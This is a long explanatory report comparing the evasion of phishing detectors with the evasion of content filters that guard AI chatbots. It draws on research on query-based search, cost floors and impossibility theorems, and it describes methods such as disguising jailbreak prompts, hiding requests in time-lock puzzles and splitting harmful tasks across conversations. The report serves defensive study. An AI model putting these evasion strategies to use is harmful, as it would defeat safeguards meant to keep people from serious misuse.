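# Evasion of phishing classifiers and what it shows about content filters on AI systems

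## How phishing detectors and AI content filters work

Phishing is a type of fraud in which someone builds a web page that imitates a bank's or an email provider's, sends people the link, and collects the passwords and card numbers they type in. *PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Pargi and colleagues, 2025), a paper that introduces a large public collection of phishing pages, reports that the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, observed almost a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. People can't check every page before a browser opens it, so this is done by phishing detectors, which are systems that judge whether a web address or page is a fake made to steal information. Many of them contain a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases.

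Companies that run AI chatbots now use the same kind of tool, called a content filter. It is a learned classifier that screens users' prompts, the model's outputs, or both, and blocks exchanges that would give someone serious help with, for example, a chemical weapon. Some users try to get past these filters, as phishers try to get past detectors. Published research on how well phishers succeed covers about two decades, while the record for content filters covers only a few years, so the phishing research is worth reading closely.

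### One web address through a phishing detector

When a person clicks a link in an email, the browser starts with the check that takes the least computation, comparing the address with a list of known bad addresses, called a blocklist. The Chromium Projects' *Safe Browsing*, a design page for the open-source code behind Google Chrome, describes the process. The browser turns the address into a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length, and looks for the beginning of that hash in a list held in memory. If there is no match, the page loads at once. Otherwise, the browser requests every full hash with the same beginning from Google's servers and shows a warning page only if one matches completely. The person can still click through the warning.

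Blocklists almost never flag a legitimate page. However, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are useless against a page that nobody has listed yet. Chrome's standard protection used to rely on a list stored on each device. According to the technology news site 9to5Google, that list updated only every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes. Google replaced it with a live list on its servers, which it expected to block 25% more phishing attempts.

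Phishing detectors use a classifier to fill the live list. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes how Google did this in the late 2000s. The system is old, but the account comes from the people who ran it and follows an address through the whole process. Candidates came from user reports (about a thousand a day) and from spam collected by Gmail (about five million addresses a day).

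The program first examined only the address. It discarded malformed addresses and any on a hand-made list of 2,778 safe sites, then converted the rest into features, the numbers a classifier uses to make its decision. A few features described the structure of the address, such as how many parts the host name had. Most recorded whether a particular word appeared, with 1 if "login" was present, for example, and 0 if it was not. The program then opened the page in a real browser, recorded where it was hosted, and computed more features from its contents, such as whether it had a password field and which words stood out compared with other pages in the same language. A single page had dozens of features, and the pages processed over a month could have more than a million different ones in total.

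To get from features to a verdict, the classifier used logistic regression. It multiplied each feature value x by a weight w learned in training and added everything up, together with a constant b:

L = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

The second line converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1, so that the score can be read as a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. If the score was above 0.5, the system marked the page as phishing and added its address to the blocklist automatically, unless the page was popular, in which case a person reviewed it first. Google retrained the classifier every day on about ten million examples from the previous three months.

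Not every detector settles for one threshold. Draganovic and colleagues obtained pages from a large security company, which they call Sigma, whose detector compares the look of a page with the sites of well-known brands. High confidence means phishing and low confidence means benign. Anything in between goes to a queue for human analysts, and users could meanwhile see those pages. Speed limits the design too. A detector that holds up the loading of a page has a few hundred milliseconds, and Dalton and colleagues leave out features about hosting for that reason, because fetching them takes too long. (Chrome also runs a model of its own, inside the browser, on pages the lists do not cover.)

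If the detector passes the page, the user is the only remaining check. Draganovic and colleagues therefore treat phishing defence as a two-step decision. A phishing page that evades the detector but looks obviously fake to the user does little harm.

### One exchange through an AI service

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a typical set of safeguards for a chatbot. An input filter checks the user's prompt and can block it before it reaches the model. The model is also trained to refuse harmful requests. If it answers one anyway, an output filter checks the answer and can stop it. A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI system to give help that these safeguards are meant to block.

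The filters learn from a written list of principles that defines which content is allowed. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had Claude write many example prompts and answers with both allowed and forbidden content, translated some, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the filters on the result. A filter trained this way learns mostly from attacks that its makers or their model thought of, whereas Google's phishing classifier learned from pages that real criminals had put online.

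To measure how much filters add to a model's own refusals, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a Claude model with and without filters. The model alone blocked 14% of the prompts, while the system with filters blocked over 95%. The 14% is a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary misuse, because Anthropic filled the set with attacks already known to work well on current models. The test also didn't let attackers see a failure and try again.

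*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version from the same company. This filter judges the answer together with the prompt, because some answers make sense only alongside the question. It also checks the answer in batches as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Running a large classifier on all text would take a lot of compute, so the system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which takes the numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability. Google's phishing classifier from 2008 used the same arithmetic, but on features that engineers chose, such as counts of words and links, whereas the probe uses features that the language model learned. The probe averages its scores over a stretch of text so that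 one odd word does not trigger it. When the average crosses a threshold, a second classifier, which is a small language model, reads the exchange, and the system makes its decision from a weighted combination of the two scores.

In a month of live traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The operator can make the first stage very sensitive without affecting users, because it only triggers a closer look. Sigma's queue is based on the same reasoning, with analysts in place of the second classifier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also has a two-stage design, but its first stage looks for a topic, such as biology, rather than signs of an attack.

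### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a trained classifier passes it. It differs from poisoning, which corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns to classify inputs incorrectly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage.

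Google's system was open to both evasion and poisoning. To evade it, a phisher could disguise a page so that its features looked innocent. Whittaker and colleagues saw little room for evasion, because a phishing page has to look like somebody else's site and ask the visitor to do something, and a program can look for both. To poison it, phishers could flood the system with harmless pages that shared some traits with phishing, so that the next day's classifier would learn to treat those traits as harmless. Google made this expensive by training on a long period and admitting no more than 150 addresses a week from any one domain.

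They also mention a third tactic, cloaking, in which phishers show Google's crawler an innocent page and their victims the real one. The classifier doesn't misjudge the harmful page, because it never receives it. Cloaking matters a good deal in practice, and a count of "missed" phishing pages that combines it with evasion will make classifiers look easier to fool than they are.

A jailbreak that gets a harmful request past an AI service's content filter is evasion too, but the same prompt must also get the model to answer. On a service without filters, an attacker has to overcome only the model's refusal training. If the filter and the refusal training fail independently, a prompt with a one in ten chance of getting past each has a one in a hundred chance of getting past both. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn that filters built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models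 they monitor.

### Feature space and problem space

A classifier works on numbers computed from a web page or prompt, and much of the research on evasion concerns the gap between the object and those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem space as the set of real objects, such as working pages or readable prompts. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z). The feature space contains these lists, which are the only input to the classifier g.

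A school canteen that bans cake might screen recipes with a small classifier that uses three numbers: the share of flour by weight, the share of sugar, and the minutes in the oven. A baker who wants a cake to pass as bread can do this easily in feature space, by lowering the sugar number until the verdict changes. In symbols, the baker finds a change δ such that g(x + δ) = bread, where g is the classifier and x is the recipe's original three numbers.

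A phishing detector may classify a web page using a list of numbers computed from it, called features, but an attacker has to submit a page, not the numbers. Changing the page to alter one feature can also alter others. For example, removing internal links raises the share of links that point to other sites, whether or not the attacker wants that. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. Some lists of features match no possible page, such as one with zero links in total and five external links. Others match thousands of pages, and no formula picks one out. The attacker therefore has to change the page, compute its features, check the verdict and repeat. The task is to find a transformation T of the page z such that g(φ(T(z))) = legitimate, where φ computes the features and g classifies them.

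Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on T, and the baker runs into all of them:

- The baker can make only the changes that a kitchen allows (available transformations).
- The result must still be a cake, or the whole exercise was pointless (preserved semantics).
- A cook who glances at the recipe should not find it absurd (plausibility).
- The trick has to survive any tidying the canteen does first, such as striking out ingredients marked "optional" (robustness to preprocessing).

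Preserving semantics means that a phishing page still looks like the bank's and still collects the password, or that a model can still understand a jailbreaker's request and answer it usefully.

Much of the best-known research on fooling classifiers used photographs, where an attacker can work out from the classifier which pixels to change and then change them. Those results do not transfer directly to security classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of security classifiers, one of which covered phishing, that found attacks borrowed from such settings produced examples that could not exist. Attacks that alter real objects can still succeed, however. Pierazzi and colleagues modified working Android malware until it evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it, using a few minutes of computing per app on average.

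### What the attacker knows

Researchers group attackers by how much they know about the classifier, because an attack that needs its source files is a different threat from one that needs only a web browser. With full knowledge (the "white box"), the attacker has the model, its parameters and its training data. Few real attackers have this much access, but testers assume it to find the worst case. With partial knowledge (the "gray box"), the attacker might know which features the classifier uses but not its weights, or might have similar training data. With query access (the "black box"), the attacker can only submit inputs and see how the classifier responds.

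An attacker who can query a classifier learns more if each answer includes the score, because the score shows whether the last change helped. If the answer is only "blocked" or "passed", most changes reveal nothing, so the search still works but takes more tries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also avoid querying the target almost entirely by training a substitute classifier, using full knowledge of the substitute to fool it, and hoping the same input fools the target. It often does, because different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

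Two attackers with "query access only" can have very different chances of success, depending on where the classifier runs. A classifier that ships inside a browser runs on the attacker's own machine, so the attacker can test against it in private. A user probing a content filter sends every attempt to the company that runs it. Vassilev and colleagues list bans, identity checks and limits on the number of queries among the available defences. A laboratory result that counts queries without considering how hard they are to make therefore leaves open whether the attack would be practical.

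### Why operators set lenient thresholds

A classifier gives each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent people. Operators mostly choose a high threshold because innocent people far outnumber attackers, so even a small error rate would flag many of them.

If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges with an AI service are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 will produce 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 9% of its flags are correct, and it blocks more than ten harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

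Dalton and colleagues give the general formula. Let R be the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches (its recall), F the false positive rate, meaning the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, and r the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful. The share of flags that are correct, the precision, is then

precision = R·r / (R·r + F·(1 − r))

When r is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on F. In the example above, a filter that catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges could raise only about 11 false flags in the million, or one for every 95,000 harmless exchanges, if nine flags in ten are to be correct.

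Dalton and colleagues also measured the effect by training several phishing classifiers, setting each to catch 90% of phishing pages, and varying how common phishing was in the test data. The results for their best model follow.

| Share of pages that are phishing | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 24% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 9% |

Several well-known phishing detectors earned their published scores on test sets in which half the pages were phishing. In practice, only about 1% of the pages that reached Google's classifier were phishing, even though most of the pages came from spam. Whittaker and colleagues calculated that the classifier needed a false positive rate of 0.1% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. They added that people who see many false warnings learn to ignore the true ones.

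Published figures for content filters are of the same order. Anthropic reported in 2025 that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. Cunningham and colleagues compare their filter's 0.05% flag rate with that figure. For a fairer comparison, they also rebuilt the older arrangement of separate input and output filters, which flagged 0.073% of live traffic. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than the new design, perhaps retraining or the choice of threshold. A flag rate of 0.05% means at most 500 false flags in a million exchanges. If 100 of those exchanges were harmful and the filter caught 95 of them, about one flag in five would be correct.

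A filter's flag rate also varies with the traffic, so a false positive rate measured on one set of chats is only a rough guide to the rate on another. Filters that Cunningham and colleagues had tuned to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of the company's own chats.

A phishing page gets through if the detector is even slightly less certain than the threshold requires. Operators set that threshold high because harmless pages are so numerous, so a page can look suspicious and still get through. Draganovic and colleagues cite a security company that recorded over 9,000 phishing pages evading its detector in a single month, and they attribute such numbers to operators who tune for few false alarms.

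### The question

Three features of phishing detection will probably recur when a classifier guards an AI model: harmful inputs are rare, thresholds are lenient, and a disguised input still has to work for the attacker. The first two follow from arithmetic. Other features are less certain to recur. A phisher has to deceive a hurried person, whereas a jailbreaker has to get a useful answer out of a model. A phisher whose page is blocklisted can put up another one, but a user who repeatedly triggers a filter may lose the account. It is not obvious whether these differences make AI filters easier or harder to evade.

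Accuracy figures don't show how well a phishing detector or content filter resists evasion. Panum, Hageman and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Adversarial Phishing Detection*, observe that decades of evaluations reported stellar results for phishing detectors while often neglecting an adversary who adapts. A content filter's score on a fixed set of old jailbreaks has the same weakness. A more informative measure is the evasion cost, the least money, time or effort an attacker needs to get a detected input passed. Theory can establish how many queries an attack needs in principle, and laboratory experiments can show whether it works on a real page or prompt. Tests of shipped products and paid contests can measure the hours and money it takes. Only field observation and operators' own records can show whether actual offenders make the effort. Whittaker and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the possible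 attacks on their system were "either limited or expensive", a forecast about evasion cost that has since been tested.

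## What theory says about the cost of evading a classifier

A phisher has no reason to run an attack that costs more than it earns. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this observation into a mathematical model that assigns costs and payoffs to both the attacker and the classifier. Later researchers dropped some of its less realistic assumptions, and a 2026 paper applied the same economic approach to phishing pages. The theory of filters on AI models comes mostly from cryptography and the theory of computation, and its conclusions are more pessimistic.

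### Evasion as a game

Suppose a filter blocks a spammer's email x. Changing it to x′ costs W(x, x′), and getting it delivered is worth ΔU. The spammer's best plan is to find the cheapest change that gets the email through, and to make it only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

The cost of evading a classifier includes any damage to the email's usefulness. A spammer could get almost any email delivered by deleting the sales pitch, but the email would then earn nothing. A defender can therefore succeed without making evasion impossible, as long as every change that gets an email past the classifier costs the spammer more than the delivered email is worth.

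Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The simulated spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each and gained 20 for each delivered email, so it could add about 20 words before the cost exceeded the gain. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails when the spammer did nothing, and all 481 when the spammer added words. A filter designed to account for added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email.

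The improved filter estimated the chance that an innocent-looking email was disguised spam. It added up the probabilities of all the spam emails that a spammer trying to change as few words as possible would have turned into exactly that email. Such a spammer picks the words that do most to make the email look innocent and stops as soon as it passes, so the disguise is fairly predictable.

This result depends on the filter's designer knowing the spammer's costs, payoff and method, and on the spammer not knowing that anyone expects the attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never stabilized. Words that helped spam get through in one round were treated as signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter then went back to treating them as harmless.

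The ordinary filter also missed more spam when false alarms were penalized more heavily. The number of spam emails it missed rose from 94 to 165 when a wrongly blocked email was treated as 1,000 times as bad as a missed spam, instead of 10 times, even before the spammer tried to evade it.

### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

Real spammers rarely know how the filter works. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore gave the attacker only query access, plus one blocked email and one that passes. They measured the cost of an email by its distance from the one the spammer would ideally send:

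a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁*| + a₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

x* is the ideal email, x is the disguised one, and each aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. The "minimal adversarial cost" is the lowest value of a(x) among all emails that pass the classifier. It is the evasion cost excluding the effort of searching for such an email.

An attacker can get close to this minimum without learning how the whole classifier works. Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as Google's did. They proved that working out whether a particular yes-or-no feature can ever affect the verdict may be extremely hard. The problem is NP-complete, and no fast general solution is known for such problems. But if all changes cost the same, an attacker can always find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.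 If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum as they like.

In practice, the search did better than the guarantee. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each one 1,000 times with each of three word lists. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list. At least half the disguises changed no more than 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst changed 50% more. Between 16% and 28% of the attacks failed at the start because the attacker couldn't find a word that changed the verdict. The filters also blocked 10% of legitimate email, which is more than any email provider would accept, and a more lenient filter would have taken fewer changes to evade.

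The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, which a spammer could send as test emails to an account of their own.

Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two inputs, so an attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying a huge number of possibilities. But such a classifier would be useless for email, because an email filter has to pass an enormous variety of legitimate messages.

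### Limits set by real pages

Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker can produce an input with any features they choose, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. Pierazzi and colleagues studied attackers who have to submit a real object. They proved that a real attack can exist only if there is also a successful attack on the feature values alone. That condition is not sufficient by itself, but the attacker is certain to succeed if they also know a realistic way to produce every permitted change in those values.

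The defender can therefore build the classifier so that the attacker can't reach any list of numbers that passes, or choose features that are hard to change separately or at all. The hardened malware classifier that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded spread its weights more evenly over its features, so that an attacker had to change more of them. This helps only if the extra changes burden the attacker.

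### The cost floor

Much depends on how costly each change is to the phisher, as a small example shows. A detector flags any page that scores 4 or more. One phishing page has three suspicious signals. Signal A adds 3 points and costs the phisher 1 unit to remove, B adds 2 points and costs 1 unit, and C adds 2 points and costs 8 units. The detector's operator is considering raising C's weight to 4 points.

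| Signals the phisher removes | Cost | Score if C weighs 2 | Score if C weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| B and C | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| A and C | 9 | 2 | 2 |

With the original weights, the phisher can evade the detector at a cost of 2 by removing A and B. Raising the weight on C increases the minimum cost to 9, but a legitimate site that shows only C then scores 4, so the detector flags it as phishing.

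No formula that uses only these three signals can avoid this. Once the phisher has removed A and B, the page has the same features as the honest site that shows only C, so the classifier has to treat the two alike. If it passes the honest site, evasion costs at most 2. The operator can accept the false alarms, find another signal, or make A and B harder to remove. If C means that the web address is new, the false alarms fall on new businesses. If one harmless page in 1,000 shows only C, flagging them all is enough to reach the 0.1% false positive rate that Google's engineers thought they could tolerate.

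Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, made the same kind of calculation for real phishing data. They used three measures:

- The minimal evasion cost, MEC(x), is the lowest total cost of changes that make the classifier pass a phishing page x that it had caught.
- The survival rate, S(B), is the share of caught pages with an evasion cost above B. It shows how many pages the detector would still stop if every phisher had a budget of B.
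- The concentration index is the share of all changes, over all the cheapest disguises, that fall on the few most frequently changed features. In the example it would be 100% for A and B.

The researchers used a public collection of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features rated as phishing-like, neutral or legitimate. They trained four types of model, logistic regression and three that combine many decision trees, and selected 300 phishing pages that all four had detected. A search program then found the lowest-cost way for each page to evade detection.

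Allagan and colleagues assigned the costs themselves, based on how long each change takes. A change that a phisher can make within a day, such as altering the page's presentation, costs one unit, while one that takes weeks, such as building up a domain's age or traffic, costs four. They chose this scale because phishing campaigns are short, with a median duration of under 21 hours according to research they cite.

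The four models classified between 92.7% and 96.5% of the test sites correctly, but each had a median evasion cost of 2. In the three models with reported survival rates, between 22% and 28% of pages were still detected when the attacker had a budget of 2, and only 2% or 3% were still detected at a budget of 4. The three most frequently changed features, all low-cost, received between 82% and 96% of the changes, depending on the model.

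The figure of 2 partly reflects the costs assigned to the features. Moving one low-cost feature all the way from phishing-like to legitimate costs 2, so the typical page was one full change, or two half-changes, away from passing. When Allagan and colleagues doubled the cost of the low-cost features in one model, the median doubled to 4. Halving or doubling the cost of the high-cost features made no difference, because the lowest-cost evasions hardly ever used them. The finding that carries over to other cost assignments is therefore how few changes a page needs and which features they involve.

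#### The proposition and its proof

Allagan and colleagues explain the similarity between the models with what they call a cost floor. Let c be the price of the cheapest possible change to any feature, and suppose that a share α of the caught pages can get through with one change at that price. Then

Pr(MEC ≤ c) ≥ α

The proof follows from the definition of evasion cost, which is the lowest cost of any disguise that works. A page with a working disguise that costs c therefore has an evasion cost of at most c. Such pages make up a share α of the total, so at least that share has an evasion cost of at most c. If α is at least one half, the median evasion cost is also at most c.

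The proposition is weaker than the paper claims. The paper presents it as a limit that no choice of classifier can overcome, but the share α depends on where the classifier draws its boundary, so a different classifier could have a smaller α. The experiments, not the proposition, show that α was large for all four models. The proposition also doesn't explain the median cost of 2. With all 30 features, about 31% of pages could get through at the minimum cost of 1, which is too few to determine the median. It does explain the median of 1 for a set of seven presentation features, where 62% of pages could get through at that cost.

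The example with signals A, B and C gives a floor that applies to every classifier using the same features, which is the effort needed to make a phishing page match some honest page that the operator has to let through. Measuring it would require good data on both honest and phishing pages, and would have to account for how many false alarms the operator tolerates.

#### How far to trust the numbers

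The study's simulated phisher can remove suspicious signs but can't add reassuring ones, so the cost to a real phisher might be lower than the study estimates. The models also use a threshold of 0.5 on data in which 44% of the sites are phishing, and an operator's more lenient threshold would lower the cost further.

On the other hand, the search program can check an unlimited number of versions and always finds the lowest-cost one. Real phishers would sometimes miss it, though this may not protect the detector much. When Allagan and colleagues limited a simpler search to 50 queries, the survival rate at a budget of 2 rose by no more than 8 percentage points with the full set of features. The program also ignores side-effect features, which could make a real disguise harder to find.

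The data are also old, dating from 2015, and lack signals that newer detectors use, such as a page's visual similarity to a known brand. Although the study is good evidence that a highly accurate detector can be easy to evade, it is weak evidence of how hard it is to evade any detector now in use.

### Signals that are costly to fake

One response to evasion is to base the verdict on signals that are hard for phishers to acquire but easy for legitimate sites, such as domain age. An honest business's domain ages as the business operates, while a phisher would have to wait weeks to run a campaign that lasts a day. Phishers can still get around this by breaking into an old website.

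Allagan and colleagues tested the idea with a set of eight features, most of them costly to change. The set still included one low-cost feature, and almost every disguise began by changing it, so the median evasion cost stayed at 2. They then assumed that a phisher could never make the costliest features look fully legitimate. Against the three tree-based models, 17% to 19% of pages then could not be disguised within a budget of 18, mainly because their low-cost feature already looked legitimate and left the phisher nothing to improve. Logistic regression became no harder to evade, and the median cost for pages that could still evade detection remained 2.

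The smaller set of features also reduced accuracy by five to six percentage points, which is a large loss for a detector that has to judge millions of harmless pages. A signal that is hard to manipulate helps only on pages where attackers have no easier way to evade the detector, so adding one achieves little until the operator also removes the easily manipulated signals or stops relying on them.

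The cost of a change can also depend on its direction. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), a paper on training classifiers to take attackers' costs into account, gives the example of malware, where adding an unnecessary software library is easier than removing one the program needs. It also counts lost income as a cost. The best signal for a defender may therefore be one that the attacker could easily remove but can't do without. For example, a phisher could delete a page's request for a password in seconds, but doing so would end the fraud.

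### Impossibility results for AI filters

Researchers working on the theory of AI filters have mostly asked whether a perfect filter could exist, rather than calculating the easiest way for an attacker to evade a given filter. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a perfect filter couldn't exist if it had to judge text by its meaning.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting the user's files. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property. No filter can therefore block all harmful code and pass all harmless code. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out a filter that is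 right nearly all the time.

Their other theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible disguise to its answer, that the user may know how to undo it, that the filter can't detect which disguise is in use, and that the filter must treat a disguised harmful text as harmful. For any innocent-looking answer, some disguise would turn a harmful text into exactly that answer. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to block the answer. The same is true of every other answer, so the filter must either block everything or pass everything.

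Under this argument, any possibility that an answer is harmful is a reason to block it. A soup recipe could in principle be a coded weapon recipe, but a filter that works with probabilities would sensibly pass it. The model also has to learn the disguise, usually from the prompt, and a filter that reads the prompt and answer together has the same instructions. Glukhov and colleagues reply that working out what complicated instructions do may require running them. An operator could still block answers that look like code or gibberish, although this would also block some that honest users want. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often a filter would fail. One of its assumptions has become more realistic since 2023, when models often made mistakes in transforming text, because they now follow such instructions much better.

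Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user could also get harmful content without disguising a request, by asking for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembling them. Even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would pass them all, because none breaks the rules on its own. The attacker does need the knowledge and skill to divide the task and put the pieces together. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and adding access controls and user monitoring.

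### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, because every exchange has to wait for the filter to run. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which the filter has to decide quickly while the model can reason at length. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this imbalance can make the filter fail.

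The theorem states, roughly, that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a method of writing harmful prompts such that the model obeys them and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle, and hides the puzzle in the random choices that go into writing an ordinary prompt. A model with enough time can recover the request, but a much faster filter can't detect the puzzle.

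The words "there exist a model" limit the result. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and they concede in the 2025 paper that its behaviour may be contrived. In *Lecture 18* (2026), their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) gives a broader reading, that the results should hold for any filter-based system. The results show that no fast external filter can protect every possible model, but it doesn't follow that a particular filter will fail on a particular model.

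"Much faster" also has a technical meaning. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million. It does not cover a filter that always uses 1% of the model's computation.

In the conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues respond to the charge that their model is unrealistic. They point out that the attacker and the model need no shared secret, so any user could trigger the behaviour. They also disguised known jailbreak prompts and tested them on two small, publicly available filters. The disguised prompts got through more often than the originals in nine of ten comparisons. Quanta Magazine reports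 that other researchers obtained forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots in a similar way. These attacks used much simpler disguises than the theorem does, so a better filter could learn to recognise them. The attacks still show that the gap in ability between filter and model is a practical weakness.

The theorem about output filters covers even filters with more computing power than the model, but it applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, for example because it appears only after someone acts on a complicated plan. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful answers are easy to identify, an output filter is trivial to build. A chemist can recognise instructions for making a known poison, so they are closer to the easy case.

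These theorems all concern filters outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a paper on detecting harm from a model's internal state, criticises such filters for ignoring what happens inside the model. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system reads that internal state. A model must decode a hidden request before answering it, so a probe may be able to detect the request without solving the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, though no theorem guarantees it.

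### Whether a prompt has a costly signal

Changing the wording of a prompt costs almost nothing, and a prompt has no equivalent of domain age. Every word is a cheap feature by the standards of Allagan and colleagues, so a filter that relied on wording alone would have a very low cost floor.

One reason to expect output filters to be harder to evade than input filters is that the attacker needs the harmful content to appear in the answer. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon must receive them in a form they can read or decode, much as a phishing page must ask for a password. Removing the instructions would get the exchange past any filter but leave the attacker with nothing. The content is harder to detect when the attacker can disguise the answer or collect it in pieces.

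Other costly signals belong to the account: its age, whether the operator has verified its owner's identity, and how often it has triggered the filter. These are the closest match to domain age, and they have the same drawback. A new customer looks like an attacker with a new account, so treating new accounts with suspicion would penalise honest newcomers.

For prompts, then, most of the evasion cost may lie in finding wording that works. Lowd and Meek count queries separately from the cost of changes, and the distinction matters more here, because an attacker can reuse a successful search. If the search costs F, each use costs e, and the attacker or others use the result N times, the average cost per use is

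e + F/N

If finding an evasion costs F = 100 and each use costs e = 1, a single use costs 101 in total, but the average over N = 1,000 uses is only 1.1. A universal jailbreak makes N large because it can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain. An operator can raise F with a better filter, or keep N small by finding and blocking the jailbreak soon after people begin to use it.

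## Laboratory experiments on phishing detectors

Allagan and colleagues calculated how easily a phisher could evade an accurate detector, but they did so by changing rows of numbers rather than actual pages. Other researchers have altered real addresses and pages and run detectors on them. Some changes had no measurable effect, while others made detection fail completely, sometimes with the same detector. The results depend mostly on which change the attacker makes and whether the attacker can find out that it worked.

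### Altered web addresses

Many detectors judge a link by its address alone, because this is quick and avoids opening a possibly dangerous page. In *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020), Sabir, Babar and colleagues tested such detectors on addresses that resemble a well-known site's, for instance by misspelling the brand name or adding a word beside it.

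The researchers started with 27,467 genuine addresses of pages with forms, all on the 100 sites that phishers most often imitate. A program then generated altered versions in about 23 milliseconds each. It used no information about the detectors and sent them no queries, so it represents about the least informed attacker possible.

The first version of the study covered 41 classifiers, six of them neural networks and the rest older types such as logistic regression. On ordinary addresses, the older types averaged 95% accuracy and the neural networks 98%. When Sabir and colleagues gave them 30,000 altered addresses, the older types let through 67% and the neural networks 68%, so the neural networks' higher accuracy gave no extra protection. Changes to single characters got through much more often than changes to whole words, probably because a new misspelling is a string absent from the classifier's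 training data.

The median altered name cost $11.99 a year to register, with prices ranging from 99 cents to $19,999.99. A phisher has to pay for the whole year even if the campaign lasts a day, but $12 is still very little if a single victim types in a card number.

Two other figures from the study are less informative than they look. Google's Safe Browsing list flagged only two of 20,000 generated names, but hardly any of those names had a page behind them, so there was almost nothing to detect. The study also reports that 64% of the generated names that were already registered served malicious purposes, but that count includes names that the brands, or companies protecting them, had bought to keep the names away from phishers.

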